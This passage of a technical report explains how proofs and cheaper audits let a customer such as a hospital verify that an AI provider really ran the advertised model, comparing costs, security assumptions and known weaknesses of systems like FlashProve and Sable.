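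The ratio also depends on the length of the answer. Solberg's test requests are almost all prompt, with only 16 generated tokens. A model reads a prompt all at once but writes one token at a time, at 37 milliseconds each in this program. With 4,000 tokens of prompt and 96 of answer, inference would take about 4.9 seconds instead of 1.86. The proof would still take about 92.5 seconds, because proving time depends on total length, so the ratio would drop to 19. The ratio would drop less for a busy provider, because it writes many customers' answers at once on the same GPU.

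Solberg also divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of baseline. FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight per token, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Newer hardware accounts for part of that improvement, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's.

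A third system, from the start-up Attestable, appears to be in the same range. Attestable reports 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights. If every weight takes part in each token, that is about 0.6 trillionths of a second per weight for each token. Xia and colleagues list Attestable's proofs at 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, much smaller than Sable's.

### What one request costs

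Solberg's GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, so the 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents. Running the model on the test request costs 0.13 cents at the same price. If the hospital sent a thousand such requests a day and wanted a proof for each, the provider would need 26 GPU-hours a day, slightly more than one GPU can provide. The proofs would cost $64 a day and total 141 gigabytes, all of which the hospital would receive. Proving the requests in groups of four would lower the daily cost to $44.

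FlashProve depends more heavily on batches. Its standard batch holds 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each, or 24,576 tokens. At 111 tokens a second, a batch takes 221 seconds, which is 9.2 seconds of GPU time per window. If an H100 also cost $2.50 an hour, a window would cost about 0.6 cents. According to the performance guide that Razzaq cites, the provider can prove a request alone at only 17.4 tokens a second. Proving a single window this way shortens the wait to 59 seconds, but uses more than six times as much GPU time as proving it in a full batch.

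Both waits are too long for a live conversation. With Sable, the doctor would have the answer after five seconds. The proof would be ready a minute and a half later, then take 11 seconds to download at 100 megabits a second and 19 seconds to check. If she held off acting on the answer until the check finished, she would wait two more minutes on each question.

Using more machines would shorten the wait for a proof. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's output from 174 to as many as 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work across several computers. A speaker at the meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* thought real-time proofs for the most capable models were increasingly plausible in the coming years. But spreading a proof over fifty GPUs doesn't reduce the total GPU time, so a real-time proof could still use fifty times as much GPU time as generating the answer.

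For an audit, the delay hardly matters. The provider can store the prompts, answers and seeds, and prove last week's answers at night on otherwise idle GPUs. An integer model gives the same result every time, so a later proof is the same as an immediate one. Waiting also makes it easier to fill batches. In Sable, anyone who checks a batch needs to see all the prompts in it, so a batch should contain only one customer's requests or go to an auditor who is allowed to read them all. The hospital could also ask for proofs of only some answers.

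An audit can deter a provider from substituting a cheaper model, because the provider could not produce valid proofs when the hospital asked for them. It comes too late to protect a patient whose doctor has already acted on a wrong answer.

### What the proofs leave out

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second counts the tokens that the model reads, nearly all of which the proof takes as given. By default, each proof confirms only the most likely next token after the window, according to the model, so a batch that takes 221 seconds confirms 24 tokens. Confirming a 96-token answer this way would take 96 proofs, about 15 minutes of GPU time and 1.8 gigabytes of storage. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but Solberg notes that its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's most likely one. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or where a reply ends,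 so an answer cut short by the provider would pass as complete.

The doctor's request is also too long for both systems. Forty pages at 500 words each come to roughly 27,000 tokens, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 is less than two pages. Solberg's longest full proof covers 16,384 tokens, and a test with about 32,000 ran out of GPU memory.

FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment covers about 16 million requests if every batch is full. One H100 would take almost five years to reach the limit, and a provider with a thousand of them would reach it in under two days. The provider would then need another 39 minutes to make a new commitment, and each customer would have to download another 6.5 megabytes. A full batch holds 24 requests, so a provider that proved requests one at a time would reach the limit after only 688,127 requests.

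Sable's commitment can be used for any number of proofs because it doesn't try to hide the weights, and its spot checks gradually reveal them. Sable arranges the weights in columns of about 8.4 million numbers, which its error-correcting code expands to 16.8 million. Each proof includes 153 spot checks, and each check reveals a group of four numbers from every column. Any half of the expanded numbers are enough to reconstruct a column, so a customer needs to see half of its 4.2 million groups. This would take about 13,700 proofs if no group were checked twice, but repeats raise the number to about 19,000.

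Those proofs would cost about $1,200 at 6.4 cents each, and a single GPU could make them in three weeks. Limiting each customer to a few proofs would not protect a secret model, because customers could pool them.

### The proved model is not quite the original

Both systems prove inference on an integer version of the model. Solberg compared the integer versions with the 16-bit originals on Wikipedia passages and two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

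| Integer model | Same next token as the original | MMLU score, original and integer | GSM8K score, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text | Not tested | Not tested |

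The loss of one or two points on the tests is small, but providers already serve 8-bit floating-point models that lose less. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 95.5% of the time and loses 0.2 points on each test. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rises by 0.7% in that version and by 8.3% in Sable's. FlashProve agrees with the original more often than Sable does, even though it starts from weights that someone else had already reduced to 4 bits. However, the models differ, and it is unclear how much the remaining disagreement matters without test scores.

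A model's behaviour can also change in ways that its scores don't show. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 answers with step-by-step reasoning. Sable's version began 527 that way, and those answers were correct less often than its direct ones. A common 8-bit integer version, unrelated to proofs, also changed its style, but in fewer cases. If the hospital had tried the original model on its 500 old cases in March, it would have to repeat the trial with the integer model that the proofs cover. Otherwise, a proof in June would confirm the use of a model that the hospital had never tested.

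The ratios above also leave out the extra GPUs needed to serve the integer model. The provider must answer with that model whenever a customer might later ask for a proof. Solberg ran 32 requests at once, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 512. The integer program produced 213 tokens a second, while SGLang produced 366 with the 8-bit floating-point model. At those rates, the provider would need 1.7 times as many GPUs for all the traffic it might have to prove, including answers for which no customer requests a proof. Much of the difference arises because the integer program processes only two prompts at a time, and better software could reduce it.

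### What could still bring the cost down

A proof must account for every intermediate number in a computation, including those a model normally discards at once. For one 4,096-token request, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers, more than three times the number of weights, and performs 108 billion table lookups. Solberg estimated from the hardware's speed that this work should take about 38 seconds on the same GPU. The actual proof takes 92.5 seconds, partly because thousands of small steps leave the GPU idle. Even a program that reached the estimate would take about 20 times as long as Solberg's inference program, so large further speedups require changing the method, the model or the chips.

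Recursion would make the proofs smaller but would not reduce the work of producing them. The provider would make a second proof that a verifier would accept the first, and send only the second. It could repeat the step until the proof was small enough to return with every answer. Solberg expects the first such step to add about 10% to the proving time. The last steps could also hide the weights, which would end the leak. So far, Solberg has built the part that proves the verifier's hashing, but not the part that would prove its arithmetic or the steps that would hide the weights.

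Better integer formats could recover some of the lost accuracy. In the attention step, the model compares lists of numbers that Sable rounds to 8 bits. Using 12 bits would remove 37% of the rise in perplexity for Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg estimates that proving would take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long for 16,384. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg divided the available precision differently between the two sides of the comparison, which removed 23% of the rise for one model and 53% for the other without affecting proving time. Model designers could also make long requests need far fewer lookups by having most layers compare each token only with recent ones, as some current models do.

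AI chips owe much of their speed to units that multiply grids of low-precision numbers. Proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime, and Xia and colleagues report that proof systems didn't use these units until very recently. Researchers have designed special chips for individual steps of a proof, but speeding up one step often makes another the slowest. Of the twenty designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had results for any AI model, and all three used image-recognition networks. Faster arithmetic would also do little for the largest rounds of Sable's lookup proofs, which already read memory at 83 to 88% of the GPU's maximum rate, so a chip would need faster memory to speed them up much further.

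## What does the proof itself ask a user to trust?

With a valid proof, the hospital doesn't have to take the provider's word for which weights the provider ran. Allen and colleagues say that forging a proof is practically impossible only "under standard cryptographic assumptions". The hospital also has to trust the people who designed and programmed the proof system, and whoever told it which commitment belongs to which model.

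### The mathematics

FlashProve and Sable both rely on hash functions, BLAKE2b in one and BLAKE3 in the other. The hospital has to trust that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. It also has to make a stronger assumption, because the provider derives its challenges from a hash. The security analysis treats the hash function as if it returned a fresh random number for each new input, which can only be approximately true because a real hash function is a fixed public program.

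Under that assumption, each hash that a cheating provider computes can raise its chance of success by at most the soundness error, which Solberg calculates to be about 2^-103. Each try at any of a proof's roughly 510,000 challenges takes at least one hash, so the number of challenges does not raise this limit. In 2025, the world's Bitcoin machines together computed around 10^21 hashes a second. A provider that controlled them all for a year would have about one chance in 400 of producing a single false proof.

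The figure comes from the weakest step, the spot checks, which a cheat passes with a probability of at most 2^-103.4. The corresponding bounds are 2^-103.9 for the lookup test and 2^-119 for one round of sumcheck. A proof with a tiny error probability can still prove a weak statement. Song aims for a total error of 2^-40 against a provider that computes 2^64 hashes, about the same margin per hash as Solberg's. But under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass.

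The spot checks depend on theorems about error-correcting codes. The probability of 0.72 that a badly wrong list survives one of Sable's checks comes from a proved bound. Many designers of similar systems assumed a better, unproved bound, which would lower that probability to about 0.5. Sable could then reach the same overall error probability with 74 checks instead of 153, and its proofs would be much smaller. In late 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and separately Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, showed that the strongest form of this assumption is false. They did not forge a proof, but anyone who had relied on that form could no longer justify using so few checks.

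Solberg uses only proved bounds, though no published theorem covers the exact way Sable combines them. The term that depends on this combination is about 2^-163, so the argument could be off by a large factor without affecting the total.

AI has started to find attacks on cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic published two from its model Claude Mythos, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026). One attacks HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against versions of the AES cipher that use fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. FlashProve and Sable don't use either scheme for hashing, but hash functions such as BLAKE3 also rely on repeated rounds for their security. To make BLAKE3 faster, its designers cut the number of rounds to 7, from 10 in its predecessor BLAKE2s. That leaves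 a smaller safety margin if AI gets better at this kind of attack. A provider could switch to another hash function, but it would have to publish new commitments to all its models.

Some proof systems commit to weights with points on elliptic curves instead. They assume that nobody can work out a secret number from the point it produces. A large quantum computer could do this with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, and its owner could then forge proofs. Nobody knows a comparable quantum attack on hash functions, and Razzaq notes that Anthropic describes FlashProve as secure against quantum computers for this reason. A quantum computer built in 2040 could not fool the hospital in 2026, but it would make old elliptic-curve proofs useless as evidence unless the hospital could show when it received them.

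### Secrets left over from the setup

Many of the elliptic-curve systems also need a trusted setup. Someone picks a secret number *s* and publishes curve points computed from *s*, *s²*, *s³* and so on. A provider can use these points to commit to a polynomial's value at *s* without learning *s*.

Suppose the provider wants to prove that *p*(2) = 7 for the polynomial *p*(*X*) = 3*X* + 1. If the claim is true, *p*(*X*) - 7 must be a multiple of *X* - 2, and here 3*X* - 6 = 3(*X* - 2). The verifier checks this equation only at the secret point *s*. If *s* is 10, the check is 31 - 7 = 3 × 8, which holds. A provider that knew *s* could claim that *p*(2) = 15 and use 2 as the multiplier instead of 3, and the verifier would accept the false value because 31 - 15 = 2 × 8.

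Designers hold a ceremony so that users don't have to trust one person with *s*. The first participant picks a number, the next multiplies it by another without seeing it, and so on. The curve points hide the running product, and each participant is supposed to delete their own number. Nobody can recover *s* unless every participant kept or leaked their number, so one honest participant is enough to keep it secret. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony collected more than 141,000 contributions. Someone who took part and deleted their number doesn't have to trust any of the others.

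A setup ceremony does not protect against a mistake in the design. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, discovered that Zcash's original setup had published some values that should have stayed secret. Anyone who noticed could have used them to counterfeit coins, even if every participant had been honest. FlashProve and Sable need no such setup, because their hash-based commitments involve no shared secret.

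### A program that computes its own challenge

In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that the transform makes insecure, but they had designed those protocols to fail. The new attack works on GKR, a standard protocol that uses sumcheck to work backwards from a program's output to its input. For any hash function the designers choose, there is a program for which a cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false output.

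Suppose the program outputs two numbers and the provider falsely claims they are (0, 0). The verifier treats a pair of numbers as a straight line, with the first value at 0 and the second at 1, and tests the claim at a single point, called the challenge. The attackers' program computes the hash that produces this challenge. If the challenge is 5, the program outputs (5, 4). The line for that output is 5 - *X*, which equals 0 at 5, as does the line for (0, 0). The false claim therefore passes at the only point the verifier tests, and the provider can prove everything else honestly.

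The program can compute the challenge because the hash covers only the claimed output and a commitment to the program's private input, and the program can obtain both. If the hospital picked the challenge itself after the provider had committed, the program could not compute it. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that any program has an equivalent version that behaves the same way but lets a dishonest prover prove any output. Testing a program's behaviour therefore gives the user no protection if a dishonest prover wrote the program.

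The fix is to use a hash function that the program cannot compute. GKR handles programs with a limited number of layers, so designers can choose a hash function that needs more successive steps than the program has layers.

A language model is poorly suited to this attack, because the proof system fixes the model's layers in advance and none of them computes a hash. Sable also commits to the model's intermediate numbers before the first challenge. To carry out the same attack, the model would have to hash a record of its own computation, including the computation of that hash. These obstacles don't rule out every related attack, and the hospital still has to trust that a real hash function is random enough.

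### Missing constraints

The equations that a proof checks are a program, usually called a circuit, and programmers make mistakes in it. The typical mistake is leaving out an equation or a limit. For example, to show that 1,000 / 16 rounds to 63, the provider adds 8 (half of 16) to 1,000 and shows that 1,008 = 16 × 63 + 0, with a remainder between 0 and 15. If the programmer forgets to limit the remainder, 1,008 = 16 × 10 + 848 also passes the check, and the provider can "prove" that the answer is 10.

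Ordinary testing rarely finds such a mistake, because every honest proof still passes. In a 2024 survey, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in proof systems of this kind. Most were in circuits, and about 96% of the circuit bugs were missing constraints. In June 2025, RISC Zero disclosed a missing constraint in its system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. A dishonest prover could make an instruction read the same number twice, so that 40 / 8 became 8 / 8 and the proof gave the answer as 1.

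A mathematical proof about the circuit can rule this out. One project on Reservoir, an index of software written in the Lean proof language, provides such a proof for SP1, a rival to RISC Zero's system. It proves that any numbers satisfying SP1's constraints give the result that the official model of the processor specifies. Such claims need careful reading, though. The Ethereum Foundation objects to an earlier announcement that SP1's instructions had been proved "correct", because that work proved only soundness, and only for some instructions.

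### What the Lean proofs of FlashProve cover

FlashProve uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that its protocol is sound, zero-knowledge and complete. Completeness means that an honest provider can produce a proof that passes.

They also wrote two verifiers, as Pogorelec describes. One is in Lean, and a theorem guarantees that it accepts only statements the soundness proof covers. It is slow, so the hospital would normally use the other, which is in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version works, but a forger would look for a malformed proof that nobody had thought to test. The hospital could therefore check daily answers with the C++ version and use the Lean verifier for any answer in dispute.

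Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Lean confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions, so a person still has to read the definitions and decide whether they describe Llama 4 Maverick. The developers supply a visualiser to help.

The prover, which runs partly in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, has not been formally verified. This does not weaken soundness, since a cheating provider could write its own prover. But a bug in the prover could leak the weights or make honest proofs fail, and bugs in GPU code are common. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that TensorLean, a tool for checking such code, proved 83 of 149 GPU programs correct and exposed 38 bugs.

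Researchers have recently extended machine-checked proofs to the code that actually runs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging app's encryption library. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) translates cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean and uses AI systems to find the proofs. With similar proofs for FlashProve's C++ verifier, the hospital would no longer have to rely on tests of the verifier.

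Lean's own proof checker can also be wrong. In August 2026, its developers published two reports on bugs that could have let it accept false theorems. AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and anyone can run a proof through all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent. The original checker verified that proof, so the argument is partly circular. But a false theorem would now have to get past several separately written programs.

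Song also used Lean, and marks each claim in the paper as machine-checked, proved by hand, assumed, measured, estimated or still open. The proof that the faster version of Song's system hides the weights is still open.

### Which model does the commitment stand for?

Neither Sable's 32-byte commitment nor FlashProve's, which is about 6.5 megabytes, contains anything that identifies the model. Solberg assumes a registry that publishes the right commitment when a model is released. The registry must also publish a hash of everything else that defines the computation, such as the lookup tables and scales. Otherwise, a provider could run the committed weights with its own table of exponentials and change the answers. The hospital's software also has to convert the doctor's text into tokens itself, because the proof covers only the tokens and the provider could prove an answer to a different question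 if it did the conversion.

If the model's developer and the provider are separate companies, the developer can sign the commitment and the hospital can check the signature. This is not enough when one company is both the developer and the provider. That company could carry out a split-view attack by signing two commitments for the same model name, then giving an auditor the one for the full model and the hospital the one for a cheaper version. Both would receive valid proofs.

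A transparency log, a public list that only grows, makes the attack harder. Browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose falsely issued website certificates. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. With four entries, the root is *R4 = H(h12, h34)*. After two more entries, it becomes *R6 = H(R4, h56)*, where *h56* is the hash of *h5* and *h6*.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If the hospital's commitment is entry 3, the operator sends *h4*, *h12* and *h56*, and the hospital computes *R6* from these and its own entry. A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. If the hospital saved *R4* last week, the operator sends *h56*, and the hospital checks that *H(R4, h56)* equals the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted one of the first four entries, the two values would not match.

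A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the hospital and the other to the auditor. Each log would pass both kinds of check. The hospital and the auditor would discover the fraud only if they compared roots, so independent organisations called witnesses do this for them. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof.

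The number of dishonest witnesses needed to defeat this depends on how many signatures users require. Suppose there are five witnesses and every user requires four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions of the log. If users accepted three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. The witnesses must also be independent of one another.

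A log lets everyone see each entry but does not stop a company from publishing a false or duplicate one, so someone has to watch for a second commitment under the same model name. FlashProve adds to this work because a busy provider needs new commitments to the same weights every few days. The provider could attach a zero-knowledge proof that the old and new commitments contain the same weights.

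If a model has open weights, the hospital can run the published conversion program and recompute Sable's commitment instead of trusting the registry. This also confirms that every weight lies between -127 and 127, which Solberg's soundness theorem assumes. FlashProve's commitment includes secret random numbers, so an outsider could recompute it only if the provider revealed them.

When the weights are closed, nobody outside the company can check that they belong to the advertised model. A one-time proof could show that the weights are in the permitted range, but not which model they come from. A company could commit to a smaller model from the first day, sell it under the larger one's name, and produce a valid proof for every answer.

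## Can cheaper checks replace a full proof?

A full proof takes dozens of times as much GPU time to produce as the answer it covers, and the hospital can get one only if the provider builds a system for it. Other checks take less computation, and some need no help from the provider. These checks give weaker evidence than a proof, or they bring back someone the hospital has to trust.

### Comparing answers from outside

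The hospital can send a service the same prompts many times and compare the answers with those from a copy of the model that it knows is genuine. Single answers differ even when the service is honest, because a model's output is partly random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two whole collections of answers.

Their test counts the positions at which two answers agree. Suppose the genuine copy answers "take with food" and "take with water", while the service answers "take after meals" and "take after lunch". Answers from the same source agree in two positions, and answers from different sources agree in one. The test adds the average agreement within each source and subtracts twice the average agreement between them, which gives 2 + 2 - 2 × 1 = 2. If both sources ran the same model, the expected result would be 0. To check whether a result of 2 could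 be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for watermarked models and quantised ones (models with weights stored at lower precision), with a 5% false-alarm rate. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

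Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that didn't fit Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Zhang and colleagues later used the same test on three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both differed from OpenAI's versions.

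Failing the test doesn't show what the provider changed, and passing it is weak evidence of honesty. The result is a squared distance, so it shrinks quickly when a provider cheats on only some requests. If 20% of the answers come from a cheaper model, the expected result is 4% of what full substitution would give, and at 10% it is 1%. Song reports that Will Cai and colleagues audited model substitution in 2025 and found that the test doesn't detect it when a provider substitutes 20% of answers or fewer. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send only those to the genuine model.

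For a closed model, genuine answers come only from the developer's own service. The hospital can use them to check a reseller, but it has nothing to check the developer against. It could still save a set of answers in March and compare them with new ones in June. That would reveal a change of model after March, but not a substitution made earlier.

### Looking inside the computation

An auditor who holds the weights needs much less text. As a model processes each token, its last layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. In TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the provider records the largest activations and their positions in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through their own copy of the model in one pass and checks that the activations match the record, apart from rounding.

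*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantisation because it uses one threshold for all models. The paper's own fingerprint uses random combinations of the activations, with a threshold fitted to each model. It detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

Such a fingerprint shows that the genuine model has processed the answer, but a cheaper model may have written it. The provider could write the answer with the cheaper model, run the text through the genuine one once, and hand over valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this would save nothing, since the provider has to run the genuine model anyway. That seems too strong, because they also say a model reads text three to five times as fast as it writes, so a provider with a cheap enough substitute could still save money.

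Their other test, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of tokens. Many serving programs pick a token by giving each candidate a score, adding a random number derived from the seed, and taking the highest total. Suppose "stop" scores 3.0 and "reduce" scores 2.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The totals are 3.2 and 3.5, so the next token must be "reduce". If the provider returned "stop", the auditor records a gap of 0.3. Rounding sometimes flips a near tie, but more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match exactly. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens.

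The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the altered service has a larger average gap than one from an honest service, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| What the provider changed | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
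| Stored the weights at 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored the attention step's memory at 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Made word choice slightly more random | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

One 96-token answer would usually be enough to detect 4-bit weights, while detecting smaller changes takes many answers. The seed also makes the test hard to evade. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the randomness of a 4-bit model until its words were, on average, as probable as the original's. A detector that used only average probability then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

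An audit in November 2025 covered five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness switched off so that no seed was needed. Groq and SiliconFlow matched their advertised precision. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their deviation. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of audit by serving the full model only when randomness is off.

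The auditor needs the model's weights, the whole context including any hidden instructions, and usually the random seed. Only the developer has all of these for a closed model. If the model is open, the hospital can hire an auditor, but it has to let the auditor read the patient's notes and trust the auditor's report.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that lets the user check the inference without running the model. The hospital encrypts its prompt, hides three check tokens at random places in it, and compares the model's output at those places with a published list. On the paper's distance scale, honest runs differed by at most 11, while a single step of further training moved the output by at least 471. A provider that processed only a random half of the tokens would include all three check tokens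 about one time in eight. The scheme needs public weights, a trusted party to compile the list, and a way to run the model on encrypted text, which itself takes a lot of computation.

### Two providers and a referee

The hospital could instead send each request to two providers that run the same open model with the same seed. It accepts the answers if they agree, and if they differ, a referee can find out which provider is wrong without rerunning the model. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum worked out this form of refereed delegation more than a decade ago, and the blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism settle disputes this way.

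After every step, each provider hashes its result together with the previous hash. The two records begin with the same hash and end with different ones, and once they differ they stay different. The referee asks both providers for the hash at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, and otherwise it began earlier. By repeatedly halving the range, the referee can find the first disputed step out of a million with about 20 questions. It recomputes only that step, which the hospital's own computer could do, using weights that the providers open from the public commitment.

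Because of rounding, two honest providers with different GPUs can get slightly different numbers, and the referee would then wrongly blame one of them. Verde, a 2025 system by Arasu Arun and colleagues, fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different GPUs give identical results. Song reports that this makes 32-bit inference on a single GPU 58 to 98% slower. An integer model like Sable's would also give identical results.

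Having two providers run the model takes far less computation than proving that it ran correctly, but the hospital has to trust that at least one provider is honest and show the notes to both. The developer of a closed model would also have to give its weights to a second company, which few developers are likely to do.

### Opening random parts of a record

A single provider can commit to a record of its computation and let the hospital check random parts. Suppose a fraction *s* of the record is wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 - *s*, and *k* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 - *s*)^*k*. The hospital therefore catches the cheat with probability

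1 - (1 - *s*)^*k*.

With 105 checks, a provider that falsified half of the record escapes detection about once in 4 × 10^31 attempts, and one that falsified 10% escapes about once in 64,000 attempts. If the provider falsified only 1% of the record, the hospital catches it just 65% of the time. If it falsified 0.1%, the hospital catches it just 10% of the time.

The formula assumes that the provider can't predict or influence the picks. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, commit to the values that pass between them, and prove the first and last chunks plus three random ones. If the random picks come from a hash of the provider's own record, the provider can keep altering the record until the picks miss the false chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per try on the small model GPT-2. At that speed, a provider that had falsified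 half of the chunks would need about eight tries, which would take a tenth of a second. The auditor should therefore supply a fresh random value after the provider has committed, and accept only one record per request.

Even if the three random chunks are picked honestly, they include one particular false chunk with probability 3/161, just under 2%, so it takes 160 independent audits to reach a 95% chance of catching it. Proving the five chunks took 21 minutes on a large server without GPUs.

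Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the full proof with random checks of activations that the provider reveals. The provider first commits to every activation in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random activation in the output layer and recomputes it from the activations and committed weights that feed into it. It then picks one of those input activations at random, recomputes it, and continues back to the prompt. Checking activations scattered across the network worked badly because two models' activations differed mostly in the late layers, and a random pick often landed in an early layer where no difference was apparent.

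The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitute that behaved very differently, and several natural ways of forging a record failed. The security argument assumes that models with very different answers also differ in many of their activations. The experiments support this assumption but can't rule out a cleverer forgery. The assumption also doesn't cover close copies, such as the same model at slightly lower precision. Each check also reveals some of the weights and activations.

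### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, Song's design for floating-point models, runs its random checks inside a zero-knowledge proof to hide the weights. It draws 105 checks from each of three pools: the work of reading the prompt, the work of writing the answer, and the choice of each token. In the hospital's requests, with 27,000 tokens of notes and a 96-token answer, writing is roughly 0.35% of the work. If the 105 checks were drawn from a single combined pool, a provider could write the whole answer with a cheap model and go undetected 69% of the time.

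The share of the record that is wrong can also be much smaller than the share of work the provider skipped. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros as its inputs and outputs, and pass most checks. Song found that skipping every other layer this way saved 38% of the computation and left only about 0.01% of the checked work wrong. The remedy is to count a block as wrong if the blocks it depends on are wrong, up to three levels back. Song estimates that a more elaborate version could still save around 70% of the work of reading a prompt while about 4% of the record looked wrong. Song declares this version out of scope because catching it would multiply the work of proving.

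Song uses 105 checks per pool so that a provider with 2^64 tries has at most a 2^-40 chance of passing when at least half the pool is wrong. Song gives no guarantee when less than half is wrong, and by the same formula, that provider could expect to hide errors in about a third of the pool. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% takes 691 checks per pool and about 6.6 times the proving work. If the client supplies the random value after the provider commits, 51 checks are enough to meet a weaker target for a half-wrong pool, a 2^-20 chance of passing after 2^30 tries.

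Song built the whole chain for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. Proving 152 tokens of prompt, reasoning and answer with all 315 checks took 65 minutes on a gaming GPU, and the proof went back only one level instead of three. A newer version with 153 checks took nine and a half minutes on a larger GPU, about 100 times as long as generating the reply. Sable takes a minute and a half to prove every step of a 4,096-token request to a model about 50 times larger, though it hides nothing and requires an integer model. So sampling has not yet made Song's proofs fast, and Song suggests proving only 1% of answers.

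The work of proving should grow more slowly than the model's size, because the proof covers only the sampled blocks. Nobody has shown this for a large model yet. Song ran Qwen3-4B with six checks instead of 153. A test on a 30-billion-weight model proved separate blocks whose weights were public, but did not tie them to the answer the user received. Song has also not yet shown that the newer version keeps weights secret, hidden which type of architecture a provider uses, or finished a standalone program that checks whole replies.

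Song's checks include a tolerance for rounding, and across five models they rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly computed blocks and rows. But an earlier test found that a default setting in PyTorch, the most common software for running models, put three quarters of the sampled results of some operations outside the tolerance. Changing the setting slows serving by 1 to 3%, and recording the computation slows it by another 1 to 13%. The verifier rejected all 13 kinds of tampering tried in a small trial, including 4-bit weights and a shortened context.

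Long documents are harder to check. At about 32,000 tokens, slightly more than the hospital's forty pages, a provider that knew which parts of the text mattered least could skip them and save a third of the computation while staying within the tolerance. Song calculated this for an ideal cheat, and a real one would save less.

### Penalties or a single answer

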